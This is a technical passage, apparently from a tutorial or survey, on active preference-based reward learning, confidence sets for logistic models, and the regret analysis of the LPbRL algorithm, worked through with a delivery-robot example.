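If the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ, the logarithm of the posterior is L(w) − (λ/2)‖w‖² plus a constant. The penalized estimate is therefore the peak of the posterior. The rest of the posterior shows which other weights remain plausible, and the learner can use that to decide what to ask next.

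*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach for robots and simulated cars. The program synthesized two continuous trajectories for each comparison instead of picking them from a stock of recordings. The trajectories obeyed the dynamics of the vehicle in a scene with other moving agents, and the program chose them so that the answer would remove as much of the distribution over reward weights as possible. In driving simulations, it converged on the right weights faster than methods that ignored earlier answers when choosing questions.

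*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses a prior that covers only weight vectors of length at most 1. The posterior has no simple formula, so the program represents it by 1,000 samples drawn with the Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends more time where the posterior is high. For each of the two possible answers to a question, the program computes the volume that answer would remove, which is the average over the samples of one minus the answer's probability. It then asks the question for which the smaller of the two volumes is largest, to guard against an uninformative answer.

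In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found that a question with two identical trajectories maximizes the volume criterion. Each answer has probability one half whatever the weights, so either one removes half the volume, but it does so uniformly and leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged. In their view, the method had worked in practice only because its optimizer got stuck on other questions before reaching this one. Even when the trajectories differed, people often could not tell them apart. For example, a robot learning how fast to move might ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better.

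They proposed maximizing the expected information gain instead. For a question Q with answer q, this is

I = H(q | Q) − E_w[ H(q | w, Q) ].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known, which is the person's own indecision. A good question therefore has an answer that the learner cannot predict but the person can give easily.

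In the delivery robot example, suppose that distance has weight 2 and that the learner considers two bump weights, −1 and −3, equally likely. The learner can offer a choice between two trips, one of which is k hundred metres longer and has k more bumps. The longer trip's score minus the shorter trip's score is then k if the bump weight is −1, and −k if it is −3.

| Feature difference | Chance she prefers the first trip, if bump weight is −1 or −3 | Volume removed | Information gained (bits) |
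|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 or 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.73 or 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| (2, 2) | 0.88 or 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| (4, 4) | 0.98 or 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

The volume criterion gives all four questions the same score. The information criterion gives the highest score to the question with the largest contrast, where one answer leaves little doubt about the bump weight. The answer "the first trip" to the (2, 2) question raises the probability that the bump weight is −1 from 0.5 to 0.88.

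In simulations and in a study with a Fetch robot, the information criterion led to faster learning than volume removal, and users reported that its questions were easier. The two criteria take about the same amount of computing. The information criterion also provides a stopping rule. If each question has a penalty measured in units of information, the robot should stop once no question's expected information exceeds its penalty. Finding the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so both criteria are used to choose only the next question.

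### Later work on active questions

The person has to wait while each question is generated, so Bıyık and Sadigh's 2018 method prepares ten at once. The ten questions with the highest individual ratings tend to be nearly identical, so the most elaborate variant of the method starts with 200 good candidates and repeatedly discards the less informative of the two most similar ones until ten remain. Batching requires more questions in total, because the answers to the first nine cannot influence the tenth. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2024) later selected dissimilar questions using determinantal point processes, a family of probability distributions that favor sets of dissimilar items.

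*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Kochenderfer, Sadigh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth functions of the features, so the score need not be linear in distance. For language models, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights. Its spread comes from the second derivative of the log-posterior at that point, which a Newton fit already computes. The method then selects pairs of strong answers or pairs whose win probability is most uncertain, and a parameter sets the balance between the two.

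The standard baseline for new methods still combines linear weights, posterior samples and information gain. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from a posterior fitted to a person's demonstrations and correct it before the first question. A person teaching a robot to carry coffee may be careful about the laptop but forget to keep the cup away from people. The standard method then wrongly infers that distance from people hardly matters, and uses its first questions to correct that mistake. The new method keeps the posterior for features that the demonstrations covered well, makes it flat for neglected ones, and concentrates it near zero for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant. In simulation, this improved on the standard method by up to 30.8%, with the largest gains when questions were few. In the user study, telling people which features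 to attend to also helped.

All these methods try to learn the weights from few answers, without counting the regret of the trajectories they ask about.

### Updating the fit without storing the data

An online learner needs new weights after every round. Fitting them from scratch becomes slower as the data grow. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, put the cost of maximum likelihood in round t at order t log t, since each climbing step goes through all t comparisons and the required accuracy calls for about log t steps. The learner also has to store every comparison. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for preference-based training of language models.)

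A one-pass method uses each comparison once and then discards it. This is possible because the log-likelihood of many past comparisons is close to a parabola near its peak, and a parabola is fully described by the position of its peak and its curvature. The learner stores the current weights wₜ and a d × d curvature matrix Aₜ. It starts with w₁ = 0 and A₁ = λI. When a comparison with feature difference x and answer o arrives, the update of Li and colleagues has four steps:

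1. Compute the prediction p = σ(⟨x, wₜ⟩) and form Ã = Aₜ + η p(1 − p) xxᵀ.
2. Move the weights to w′ = wₜ + η(o − p) Ã⁻¹x.
3. If w′ is longer than W, replace it with the closest allowed weights, measuring distance by √(uᵀÃu). The result is wₜ₊₁.
4. Compute the new prediction p⁺ = σ(⟨x, wₜ₊₁⟩) and set Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ + p⁺(1 − p⁺) xxᵀ.

The second step updates the weights using the gradient from a single comparison, divided by the accumulated curvature. The weights therefore change little in directions that many comparisons have already covered, and a lot in new directions. The projection in the third step is an easy convex problem, unlike the projection through gₜ.

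With η = 1 and λ = 1, running this update on the robot's ten distance comparisons gives a distance weight of 0.89 if the two losses come first and 0.88 if they come last, so the order of the data now has a small effect. The full fit with the same penalty gives 0.90.

The time per round no longer depends on t, only on the number of features, d. Zhang and colleagues, who proved similar results for a wide class of generalized linear models, report that the update takes order d³ time. Li and colleagues reduce this to order d² by updating the inverse of the matrix directly, which is possible because each comparison changes the matrix by a single outer product.

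| Method | Time in round t | Old comparisons stored |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, fitted from scratch | order t log t | all |
| One-pass update with an exact loss for the newest comparison | order log t | none |
| One-pass update of Li and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues | constant in t | none |

In theory, the one-pass method loses little accuracy, since its error bounds are about as good as those for maximum likelihood. However, the constants in the bounds are conservative. With two features, and feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, the theorem of Li and colleagues sets λ to about 840, while one comparison adds at most 1 to the curvature in any direction. The starting matrix would therefore outweigh the data for at least the first 800 rounds. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the most accurate method based on maximum likelihood had the lowest regret. When the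 outcomes were counts instead of wins and losses, the one-pass method needed about a thousandth of that method's computing time and had modestly higher regret.

Li and colleagues also tested their method on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used the 4,096 numbers in the model's last layer as fixed features of an answer and fitted only the weights. A matrix for that many features has almost 17 million entries, so they used an approximate update that avoids building the matrix and takes time proportional to the number of features, d. When the program chose which pairs to label, the one-pass fit correctly predicted 70.4% of held-out preferences after 1,489 seconds of training, against 69.8% after 4,982 seconds for maximum likelihood. With randomly chosen pairs, it was also more than three times as fast but slightly less accurate, at 69.0% against 69.5%. The theorem does not strictly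 cover these results, because the approximation replaces the accumulated curvature with a rough substitute.

### When the features are learned too

Large reward models usually learn their features as well as the weights. A neural network with parameters θ takes a trajectory and returns a score r_θ(τ), and the preference probability becomes σ(r_θ(τ₁) − r_θ(τ₂)). Training maximizes the same log-likelihood. The gradient for one comparison is

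(o − p) · ( ∇r_θ(τ₁) − ∇r_θ(τ₂) ),

again the prediction error times a difference. In the linear model, ∇r is just φ(τ). In a network it changes as θ changes, so the log-likelihood is no longer concave in the parameters, and two training runs can end with different scores for the same trajectory. In online training of language models, as *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes it, each round fits the reward model with this loss, improves the policy against it, and collects new comparisons from the improved policy.

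Keeping a posterior over millions of parameters is impractical, so many researchers train several networks and measure uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let the parameters vary in only 200 directions and keep a normal distribution over those. An extended Kalman filter, which treats the network's prediction as linear near the current estimate, updates the distribution from the newest comparison alone. On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, the method predicted preferences as well as or better than four alternatives and ran about five times as fast as five separately trained networks. But a normal distribution has one peak, which suits one person's preferences. When the answers came from a crowd, neither this method nor the alternatives predicted them well.

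## How far can the fitted weights be from the true ones?

After twenty comparisons, the delivery robot's fitted weights were (1.39, −0.85), while the true weights were (2, −1). In practice the true weights are unknown, so we have to estimate the size of the error from the data.

The textbook method estimates the error from how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. If the curve is sharp, a small change in the weights makes the person's answers much less probable, so the error is likely to be small. The information matrix, Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ, is the second derivative from the previous section with its sign reversed. The robot's ten distance comparisons have a fitted probability of 0.8 and contribute 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6. The ten bump comparisons contribute 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1. The matrix therefore has 1.6 and 2.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse approximates the variance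 of the estimate, which gives standard errors of 0.79 for the distance weight and 0.69 for the bump weight.

For the feature difference (1, 2), which the person never judged, the variance of the log-odds is 1/1.6 + 4/2.1 = 2.5, so the standard error is about 1.6. The fitted log-odds are −0.31, and a rough 95% range runs from −3.4 to 2.8, which corresponds to preference probabilities from 0.03 to 0.94.

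This calculation assumes that the sample is large enough for the log-likelihood to look like a parabola, and that the questions were fixed in advance. An online learner starts with no data and chooses each question based on earlier answers, so regret guarantees need error bars that hold without these assumptions.

### The data matrix

The data matrix from the previous section, Vₜ = κλI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, defines a norm, ‖u‖_V = √(uᵀVu), whose square is

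‖u‖²_V = κλ‖u‖² + Σᵢ ⟨xᵢ, u⟩².

If u is the difference between two weight vectors, then ⟨xᵢ, u⟩ is the difference between the score gaps they give for comparison i. Two weight vectors are far apart in this norm if their score gaps differ in many past comparisons, but they can be close even if they give very different scores to trips that nobody has compared.

The weights within a given V-distance of the estimate form an ellipsoid, narrow in directions the learner has tested often and long in the others. In the cluttered warehouse, where every extra hundred metres brought two bumps, a hundred comparisons with difference (1, 2) add 500 to V in that direction. They add nothing in the direction (2, −1), where only the penalty term κλ limits the ellipsoid's length.

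For any feature difference x, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

|⟨x, w − wₜ⟩| ≤ ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} · ‖w − wₜ‖_V, with ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} = √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

So the error in a predicted score gap is at most the radius of the ellipsoid times ‖x‖_{V⁻¹}. The second factor depends on which questions the learner asked, not on the answers. Filippi, Cappé and colleagues showed in *Parametric Bandits* (2010) that each new comparison reduces it for every x except those at right angles to the new difference, as measured by V⁻¹. The reduction is largest when x and the new difference are parallel. The table shows how a twenty-first comparison would change ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} for the robot's difference (1, 2). It ignores the penalty, so V starts as diag(10, 10).

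| Feature difference in the new comparison | Squared norm of (1, 2) afterwards |
|---|---|
| No new comparison | 0.500 |
| (2, −1) | 0.500 |
| (1, 0) | 0.491 |
| (0, 1) | 0.464 |
| (1, 2) | 0.333 |

The learner can thus reduce its uncertainty about a pair of trips without comparing that pair.

### Near-certain choices and κ

The data matrix counts every comparison equally, but the information matrix multiplies each one by p(1 − p), which is the slope of the logistic curve at the true score gap. The learner doesn't know that gap, so the theory uses the smallest slope possible. The curvature constant is

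κ = max 1/σ′(⟨x, w⟩), over all allowed x and w.

For the logistic curve, 1/σ′(z) = 2 + eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ. The last column of the table shows how many times a person would have to judge the same pair to reduce the standard error of its score gap to 0.5.

| Score gap z | Chance that the worse trip wins | 1/σ′(z) | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 5.1 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 9.5 | 38 |
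| 5 | 0.007 | 150 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 22,000 | 88,000 |

We can learn little about the size of the gap from a near-certain choice, because different gaps lead to the same answers. At a gap of 10, the worse trip wins once in 22,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 9, once in 8,100. In either case, a person who judged 1,000 pairs would probably pick the better trip every time. A reward estimate can therefore be far from the truth and still predict almost the same answers, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*.

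Large values of κ are common in practice. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, give the example of online advertising, where a user might click on an advertisement once in a thousand views, which makes κ about 1,000. (Whether regret must grow with κ is the subject of a later section.)

The definition of κ needs care when the data are comparisons. In the work of Faury and colleagues, x is the feature vector of a single option. Pacchiano and colleagues keep their definition and take the maximum over vectors x of length at most B. But in their model x is the difference between two feature vectors, which can have length 2B. The score gap can then reach 2BW instead of BW, and κ roughly squares:

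| BW | κ for vectors of length B | κ for vectors of length 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 57 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,000 |

The proofs require a slope of at least 1/κ for every pair the learner compares, so the last column is the safe one to use. This changes the number that goes into the theorems but not their form. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits* uses the wider range and sets κ to about e²ᴮ, where B bounds the reward itself.

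### The confidence ellipsoid

Pacchiano and his co-authors use the set of all weights w that satisfy

‖w − wₜ‖_{Vₜ} ≤ 2κβₜ, where βₜ = √λ W + √( log(1/δ) + 2d log(1 + tB/(κλd)) ).

Here wₜ is the projected estimate from the previous section and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights w* are in the set in every round.

The projection and an early form of this error bound come from Filippi and colleagues. The set itself, for vectors of length at most 1, appears in the paper by Faury and colleagues, where it represents the older approach that they go on to improve. Their proof has three steps, which explain each part of the radius:

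1. By the mean value theorem, the predicted totals satisfy gₜ(w*) − gₜ(wₜ) = G(w* − wₜ), where G resembles V but multiplies each comparison by an average slope of σ. No slope is below 1/κ, so G is at least V/κ in every direction. Using this fact twice costs a factor of √κ each time, and the distance between the weights is at most κ times the distance between the totals.
2. Among the allowed weights, wₜ has the total closest to that of the penalized estimate ŵ, so the total for w* is at least as far away. By the triangle inequality, the totals for wₜ and w* are at most twice as far apart as those for ŵ and w*. This is the factor of 2. It disappears if ŵ already has length at most W, which Filippi and colleagues found was always so in their examples.
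3. The gap between the totals for ŵ and w* comes from the person's random errors and the penalty. The penalty contributes at most √λ W, and the second square root in βₜ bounds the random errors.

The log(1/δ) term inside that square root grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises it only from 3.0 to 6.9. The other term grows linearly with the number of features d, because noise can push the estimate in d directions, and logarithmically with the number of rounds. If differences can have length 2B, the standard argument replaces B with 4B² inside the logarithm, which has little effect.

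For the delivery robot, suppose W equals the length of the true weights, √5, the learner only compares trips whose features differ by a vector of length at most 1, λ = 1, and δ = 0.05. Then κ is 11.5. After the twenty comparisons, βₜ is 4.6 and the radius 2κβₜ is 106. Since V is 21.5 in each direction, the set is a disc that extends 106/√21.5 ≈ 23 from the estimate. The learner already knows that the weights have length at most W ≈ 2.24, so the set excludes none of the allowed weights. It could not exclude any until about 2,500 comparisons, split evenly between distance and bumps.

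Filippi and colleagues also found that their algorithm performed poorly for moderate sample sizes when they used the error bars from their proof. They blamed inequalities such as Cauchy-Schwarz, which loosen the bound a little each time they are applied. In their experiments they used smaller error bars, which grow with √κ instead of κ and are based on a large-sample argument. They had no proof that these were valid for finite samples or for questions chosen adaptively.

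### Why the set must hold in every round

An ordinary 95% confidence set misses the true weights 5% of the time. If the learner computed a new set in each of 1,000 rounds, about 50 would miss on average. If just one miss leads the learner to wrongly rule out the best policy in round 30, it may stop testing that policy and never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

Choosing questions based on past answers also distorts ordinary estimates. Suppose the learner keeps asking a person about the longer trip until she rejects it once. Her true probability of choosing the longer trip is 0.88, but the observed fraction of times she chose it averages only 0.71, because the learner always stops just after a rejection.

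*Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (Clerico, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes confidence sets from confidence sequences. A confidence set contains the true weights with probability 1 − δ at one fixed sample size. A confidence sequence, which online learning theory requires, has one set for each sample size, and with probability 1 − δ all of these sets contain the true weights.

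The usual proof uses an imaginary forecaster who announces a probability for each answer before seeing it. After each answer, we divide the probability the forecaster gave it by its true probability, then multiply these ratios over all rounds. Suppose the person prefers the longer trip with probability 0.88 and the forecaster announces 0.73. The ratio is 0.83 if the longer trip wins and 2.25 if it loses, so its average is 0.88 × 0.83 + 0.12 × 2.25 ≈ 1. The average is 1 for any forecast and any question, so it doesn't matter how the learner chose the pair.

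The running product is therefore like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. It starts at 1 and can't become negative. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that it reaches 1/δ in any round is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the forecaster never makes the recorded answers twenty times as probable as the true weights do. The learner can then discard any weights once the forecaster makes the answers twenty times as probable as those weights do. The bound on the random errors in βₜ uses the same kind of inequality, applied to an exponential function of those errors.

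### Sharper confidence sets

The ellipsoid is so large mainly because it uses the worst slope, 1/κ, for every comparison. Faury and colleagues replaced V with a matrix that uses the local slope at each candidate w:

H(w) = Σᵢ σ′(⟨xᵢ, w⟩) xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI.

The slope σ′ is also the variance of a yes-or-no answer, so a near-certain comparison provides little information but also has little noise. Faury and his co-authors proved an inequality that accounts for this variance. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and the estimate needs no projection, the radius of the resulting confidence set has a factor of 1 + 2W in place of κ. The set is no longer an ellipsoid, because the measure of distance depends on the candidate weights.

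A simpler approach is to keep every allowed w whose log-likelihood is within some margin of the best fit's. *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out that such sets take their shape from the likelihood. For example, if the longer trip won ten comparisons out of ten, the set would exclude strongly negative distance weights but no large positive ones.

The margin has to allow for the best fit using hindsight, which the forecaster lacks. Clerico and colleagues proved that a margin of log(1/δ) plus the forecaster's regret is enough, where regret is the log-likelihood it loses compared with the best fit. The learner needs only a bound on this regret, so it never has to run the forecaster. After n comparisons, the optimal margin is of order d log n + log(1/δ). This framework recovers the best earlier confidence sets and provides new ones, such as smaller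 sets for problems where only a few of the d weights are nonzero.

Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, give a margin with explicit constants. For yes-or-no answers, and differences of length at most 1, it is

log(1/δ) + d log( max(e, 2eWLₜ/d) ), with Lₜ = (1 + W/2)(t − 1).

The margin contains no κ, and W appears only inside the logarithm. In the best earlier result of this kind, W multiplied log(1/δ). To derive their margin, Lee and colleagues average the likelihood over a small region around the best fit. Shrinking the region keeps the average closer to the peak likelihood, but the region then takes up a smaller share of the allowed weights, which adds d times the logarithm of the shrinkage factor to the margin. The formula balances these two effects.

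For the robot's twenty comparisons and δ = 0.05, the margin is 14.1. The standard large-sample set for two weights has a margin of log(1/δ) = 3.0. The other 11.1 comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for any sample size, in every round, and for adaptive questions. The weights (−2, 1), which exactly reverse the person's true preferences, have a log-likelihood 16.3 below the best fit, so the new set excludes them, which the older ellipsoid cannot do.

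The log-likelihood at (0, 0), which represents complete indifference, is only 2.75 below that of the best fit, so even the large-sample set includes this point. If the win rates stayed at 80% and 30%, Lee and colleagues' set would exclude it after about 130 comparisons. The ellipsoid with radius 2κβₜ would exclude it after about 24,000, or about 5,000 without the factor of 2.

Ellipsoids remain popular because they make it easier to compute the highest plausible score gap for x, which is the fitted gap plus the radius times a norm of x. A likelihood set requires a separate optimization for each x. Lee and colleagues also provide an ellipsoid that contains their likelihood set and uses the local slopes at the best fit, but it is considerably larger than the likelihood set. In the robot example, it includes (−2, 1) again.

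In 2025, Zhang and colleagues built a tight confidence set around their one-pass estimate, so the learner needs no old data for its error bars either. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) covers logistic models with infinitely many features, though its use of simple ellipsoids makes some constants worse. *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (2026) applies the margin of Lee and colleagues to a mixture of numerical rewards and comparisons. It includes an extra factor of 2 for the comparisons, because the difference between two vectors of length 1 can have length 2. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) starts from a likelihood set for similar data and relaxes it to an ellipsoid. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits* uses a likelihood set for rewards that need not be linear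 in any features. Without linear features, there is no data matrix, so the learner measures its uncertainty by how much the reward functions still in the set differ on a pair.

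## How does an online learner choose what to compare, and what regret does it guarantee?

Average regret counts both policies in a comparison, so an online learner should play two policies that are probably good. They should also differ in some way it has not tested much, because otherwise the person's answer will add little information. To do both, LPbRL (Logistic Preference-based Reinforcement Learning), the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, discards every policy that is clearly worse than some other policy, then compares the two remaining policies whose difference is most uncertain.

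The basic version of LPbRL assumes that the learner knows the dynamics P. The learner can then calculate a policy's average features, φ(π), without running the policy, by averaging φ(τ) over the trajectories that π can produce. The policy's score is ⟨φ(π), w*⟩, so only the weights w* are unknown.

### The algorithm

LPbRL uses two data matrices. The matrix V from the previous sections contains the feature differences of the trajectories that the person compared. The second matrix, V̄, contains the average feature differences of the policies that produced them:

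V̄ₜ = κλI + Σᵢ ( φ(πᵢ¹) − φ(πᵢ²) )( φ(πᵢ¹) − φ(πᵢ²) )ᵀ, summed over the rounds before t.

Round t has five steps:

1. Fit the weights by penalized maximum likelihood and project them onto the allowed length, which gives wₜ.
2. Keep a policy π if, for every other policy π′, ⟨φ(π) − φ(π′), wₜ⟩ + γₜ ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_{V̄⁻¹} ≥ 0.
3. Among the policies kept, find the pair with the largest ‖φ(π¹) − φ(π²)‖_{V̄⁻¹}.
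4. Run each of the two policies once and ask the person which trajectory she prefers.
5. Add the new feature differences to V and V̄.

The inner product in step 2 is the estimated lead of π over π′, which is negative if π is behind. The other term is a margin of error. The learner drops π only if some other policy leads it by more than the margin. The multiplier is

γₜ = 2κβₜ + α, where α = 20BW √( d log( T(1 + 2T)/δ ) ).

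The term 2κβₜ is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid, and α accounts for the difference between V and V̄. Because α contains T, the learner must choose the number of rounds in advance.

### One round for the delivery robot

After its twenty comparisons, the delivery robot had fitted weights of (1.39, −0.85). Suppose the average feature differences matched the ones the person saw. Ignoring the penalty, V̄ is then diag(10, 10). The robot can choose among four policies:

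| Policy | Average distance (hundreds of metres) | Average bumps | Fitted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2.46 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2.16 | 4 |
| C | 3.5 | 3 | 2.31 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1.08 | 2 |

We take γ = 2 for illustration, although the theory requires a much larger value. Policy A leads D by 1.39. Their features differ by (1, 0), which has a norm of √(1/10) = 0.32, so the margin is 0.63 and the robot drops D. Policy A leads B by only 0.31. Their features differ by (1, 2), which has a norm of √(5/10) = 0.71, so the margin is 1.41 and the robot keeps B. It also keeps C.

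Among the three survivors, A and B are the most uncertain pair, with a norm of 0.71, compared with 0.35 for the pairs that include C. The robot therefore plays A against B. Both have a true score of 4, so the round adds no regret. Playing A against D would have added 1 to the regret, and the robot would have learned less.

### Why the two policies should be good but different

A learner that compared the most dissimilar policies it could find would learn quickly, but it would keep incurring regret by running bad policies after it had identified them as bad.

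If each pair of policies were treated as a single option whose reward is 1 when the first policy wins, an algorithm for ordinary bandits would learn to compare the best policy with the worst one, because that pair has the highest expected reward. A learner that settled on this pair would have linear regret. In the 2021 version of their paper, Pacchiano and colleagues say this is why they could not simply reuse methods for numerical rewards.

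LPbRL avoids both problems because the uncertainty of the pair it plays also limits the regret. With high probability, the best policy is among the survivors. If it is much better than the policies the learner plays, the learner must be very uncertain about the difference, since it would otherwise have dropped them. The learner always plays the most uncertain pair of survivors, so that pair is at least as uncertain, and a round with high regret must also be informative.

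The rule comes from Maximum-Informative-Pair, a dueling-bandit algorithm that Saha and Gopalan (2020) presented in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*. In their setting, the learner receives a new set of K items in each round and chooses two of them. The algorithm plays random pairs until it has tested every direction, and then plays the most uncertain pair of promising items. LPbRL applies the same idea to policies, but the person sees only one random trajectory from each.

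### From trajectories to average features

The confidence ellipsoid limits the distance between wₜ and w* in the V-norm. Regret depends on average features, so the proof needs a similar limit in the V̄-norm.

The two matrices can differ a lot. Suppose two policies usually cover the same distance, but the first goes a thousand metres further in one run out of ten. Its average lead is a hundred metres, so each comparison adds 1 to V̄ in the distance direction. There is a 59% chance that the first five comparisons all show trips of equal length. In that case V̄ has grown by 5 in that direction, but V has not grown, and the comparisons have given no information about the distance weight.

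This can only be a matter of bad luck. In any direction, V grows by the square of the actual difference and V̄ by the square of the average difference, and the mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean. In the example, V grows by 100 in one round out of ten, or by 10 per round on average, while V̄ grows by 1. Pacchiano and his co-authors proved that, with high probability, the following holds in every round:

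‖w* − wₜ‖²_V̄ ≤ 2‖w* − wₜ‖²_V + 84B²d log( T(1 + 2T)/δ ) ‖w* − wₜ‖².

The last factor is at most 4W², because both weight vectors have length at most W. Taking square roots and rounding up gives

‖w* − wₜ‖_V̄ ≤ Γ, where Γ = 4κβ_T + α.

The published algorithm uses 2κβₜ in its multiplier, but the proof requires 4κβₜ. This seems to be a slip, and it affects only the constants. The steps below use Γ as the multiplier.

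### Why the best policy survives

Let π be any other policy. The true lead of π* over π is at least zero. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the estimated lead differs from the true one by at most

‖φ(π*) − φ(π)‖_{V̄⁻¹} · ‖w* − wₜ‖_V̄ ≤ Γ ‖φ(π*) − φ(π)‖_{V̄⁻¹}.

The estimated lead plus this margin is therefore at least zero, which is the condition for keeping π*. As long as the error bound holds, the learner never drops the best policy.

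### The regret of one round

Let uₜ be the uncertainty of the pair that the learner plays, ‖φ(πₜ¹) − φ(πₜ²)‖_{V̄⁻¹}. The policy πₜ¹ passed the test against π*, so its estimated shortfall is at most Γ‖φ(π*) − φ(πₜ¹)‖_{V̄⁻¹}. The true shortfall can exceed the estimate by the same amount again, so

s(π*) − s(πₜ¹) ≤ 2Γ ‖φ(π*) − φ(πₜ¹)‖_{V̄⁻¹} ≤ 2Γuₜ.

The last inequality holds because π* and πₜ¹ both survived, and the learner chose the most uncertain pair of survivors. The same argument applies to πₜ². The round's regret is the average of the two shortfalls, so it is also at most 2Γuₜ.

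Adding up the rounds gives R_T ≤ 2Γ Σₜ uₜ. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality also implies that a sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. Therefore

R_T ≤ 2Γ √T · √( Σₜ uₜ² ).

If the sum of squares grows only logarithmically, regret grows like √T apart from logarithmic factors.

### Why the uncertainty adds up slowly

The sum of squares is limited because each uncertain comparison makes later ones less uncertain. The exact statement is called the elliptical potential lemma, and its usual proof follows the determinant of V̄. Adding the outer product from round t multiplies the determinant by 1 + uₜ²:

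det V̄ₜ₊₁ = det V̄ₜ · (1 + uₜ²).

The volume of an ellipsoid of fixed radius in the V̄-norm is proportional to 1/√(det V̄). A comparison with uₜ = 1 shrinks this volume by 29%, and one with uₜ = 0.1 shrinks it by 0.5%.

The determinant can't grow very fast. Feature differences have length at most 2B, so each round adds at most 4B² to the sum of the eigenvalues of V̄. For a given sum, the determinant is largest when all d eigenvalues are equal. Taking logarithms, we get

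Σₜ log(1 + uₜ²) ≤ d log( 1 + 4B²T/(dκλ) ).

If κλ is at least 4B², then uₜ is at most 1, and for such values uₜ² ≤ 2 log(1 + uₜ²). This gives the lemma:

Σₜ uₜ² ≤ 2d log( 1 + 4B²T/(dκλ) ).

We can check this directly in a simple case. Suppose κλ = 1 and the learner tests d directions in turn, with differences of length 1. The squared uncertainty in each direction is 1, ½, ⅓ and so on over successive tests, which adds up to roughly log(T/d) per direction after T rounds. With two directions and 10,000 rounds, the squared uncertainties add up to 18.2 and the uncertainties themselves to 280. The lemma and the Cauchy-Schwarz step give limits of 34.1 and 584, each about twice the actual sum.

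Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020), in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*, give another proof that follows the eigenvalues one by one. They measure the uncertainty just after each comparison and show that its square is at most the sum of the relative increases in the eigenvalues. The bound contains a logarithm because the relative increases of a growing number add up to at most the logarithm of its total growth. They also cite an example with a single feature in which the summed uncertainty reaches order √(T log T). The logarithm in the lemma is therefore necessary, although a different proof of the regret bound might avoid it.

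### Theorem 1

Putting the steps together, Pacchiano and colleagues state the following theorem for δ ≤ 1/e and λ ≥ B/κ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ ( 4κβ_T + 2α ) √( 2Td log( 1 + TB/(κd) ) ).

Both β_T and α grow like √d, and the square root on the right contributes another √d. For fixed B and W, the bound is therefore of order κd√T, up to logarithmic factors. The paper's summary of the theorem omits a term and makes the bound appear to grow like √κ, but the same paper's bound for unknown dynamics has κd√T as its leading term.

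The abstract gives the bound as Õ(SHd log(T/δ)√T), where S is the limit on the length of the weight vector, not the number of states as is usual in reinforcement learning. The 2021 version called this limit S, and the published version renamed it W but left the abstract unchanged. The factor H comes from B, which can grow with the length of the episode. As the paper states explicitly, the number of states does not appear in the theorem. With known dynamics, the learner only has to estimate d weights, however many states the environment has.

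The bound does not depend on the number of policies either. Saha and Gopalan's second algorithm, which compares items in stages, has a bound of order √(dT log K) for K items. This is better than d√T when K is small. But the small environment from earlier, with 10 states and 5 steps, has about 10³⁰ policies that ignore the history, so log K is about 69. If the features are the 40 state-action counts, √(d log K) is about 53, which is more than d = 40. Including policies that use the history would make K far larger.

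The published statement needs some small corrections:

- The proof requires 8κβ_T in place of 4κβ_T, because of the slip in the multiplier.
- The constant κ has to cover feature differences of length 2B, as the previous section explained. The penalty should also satisfy κλ ≥ 4B².
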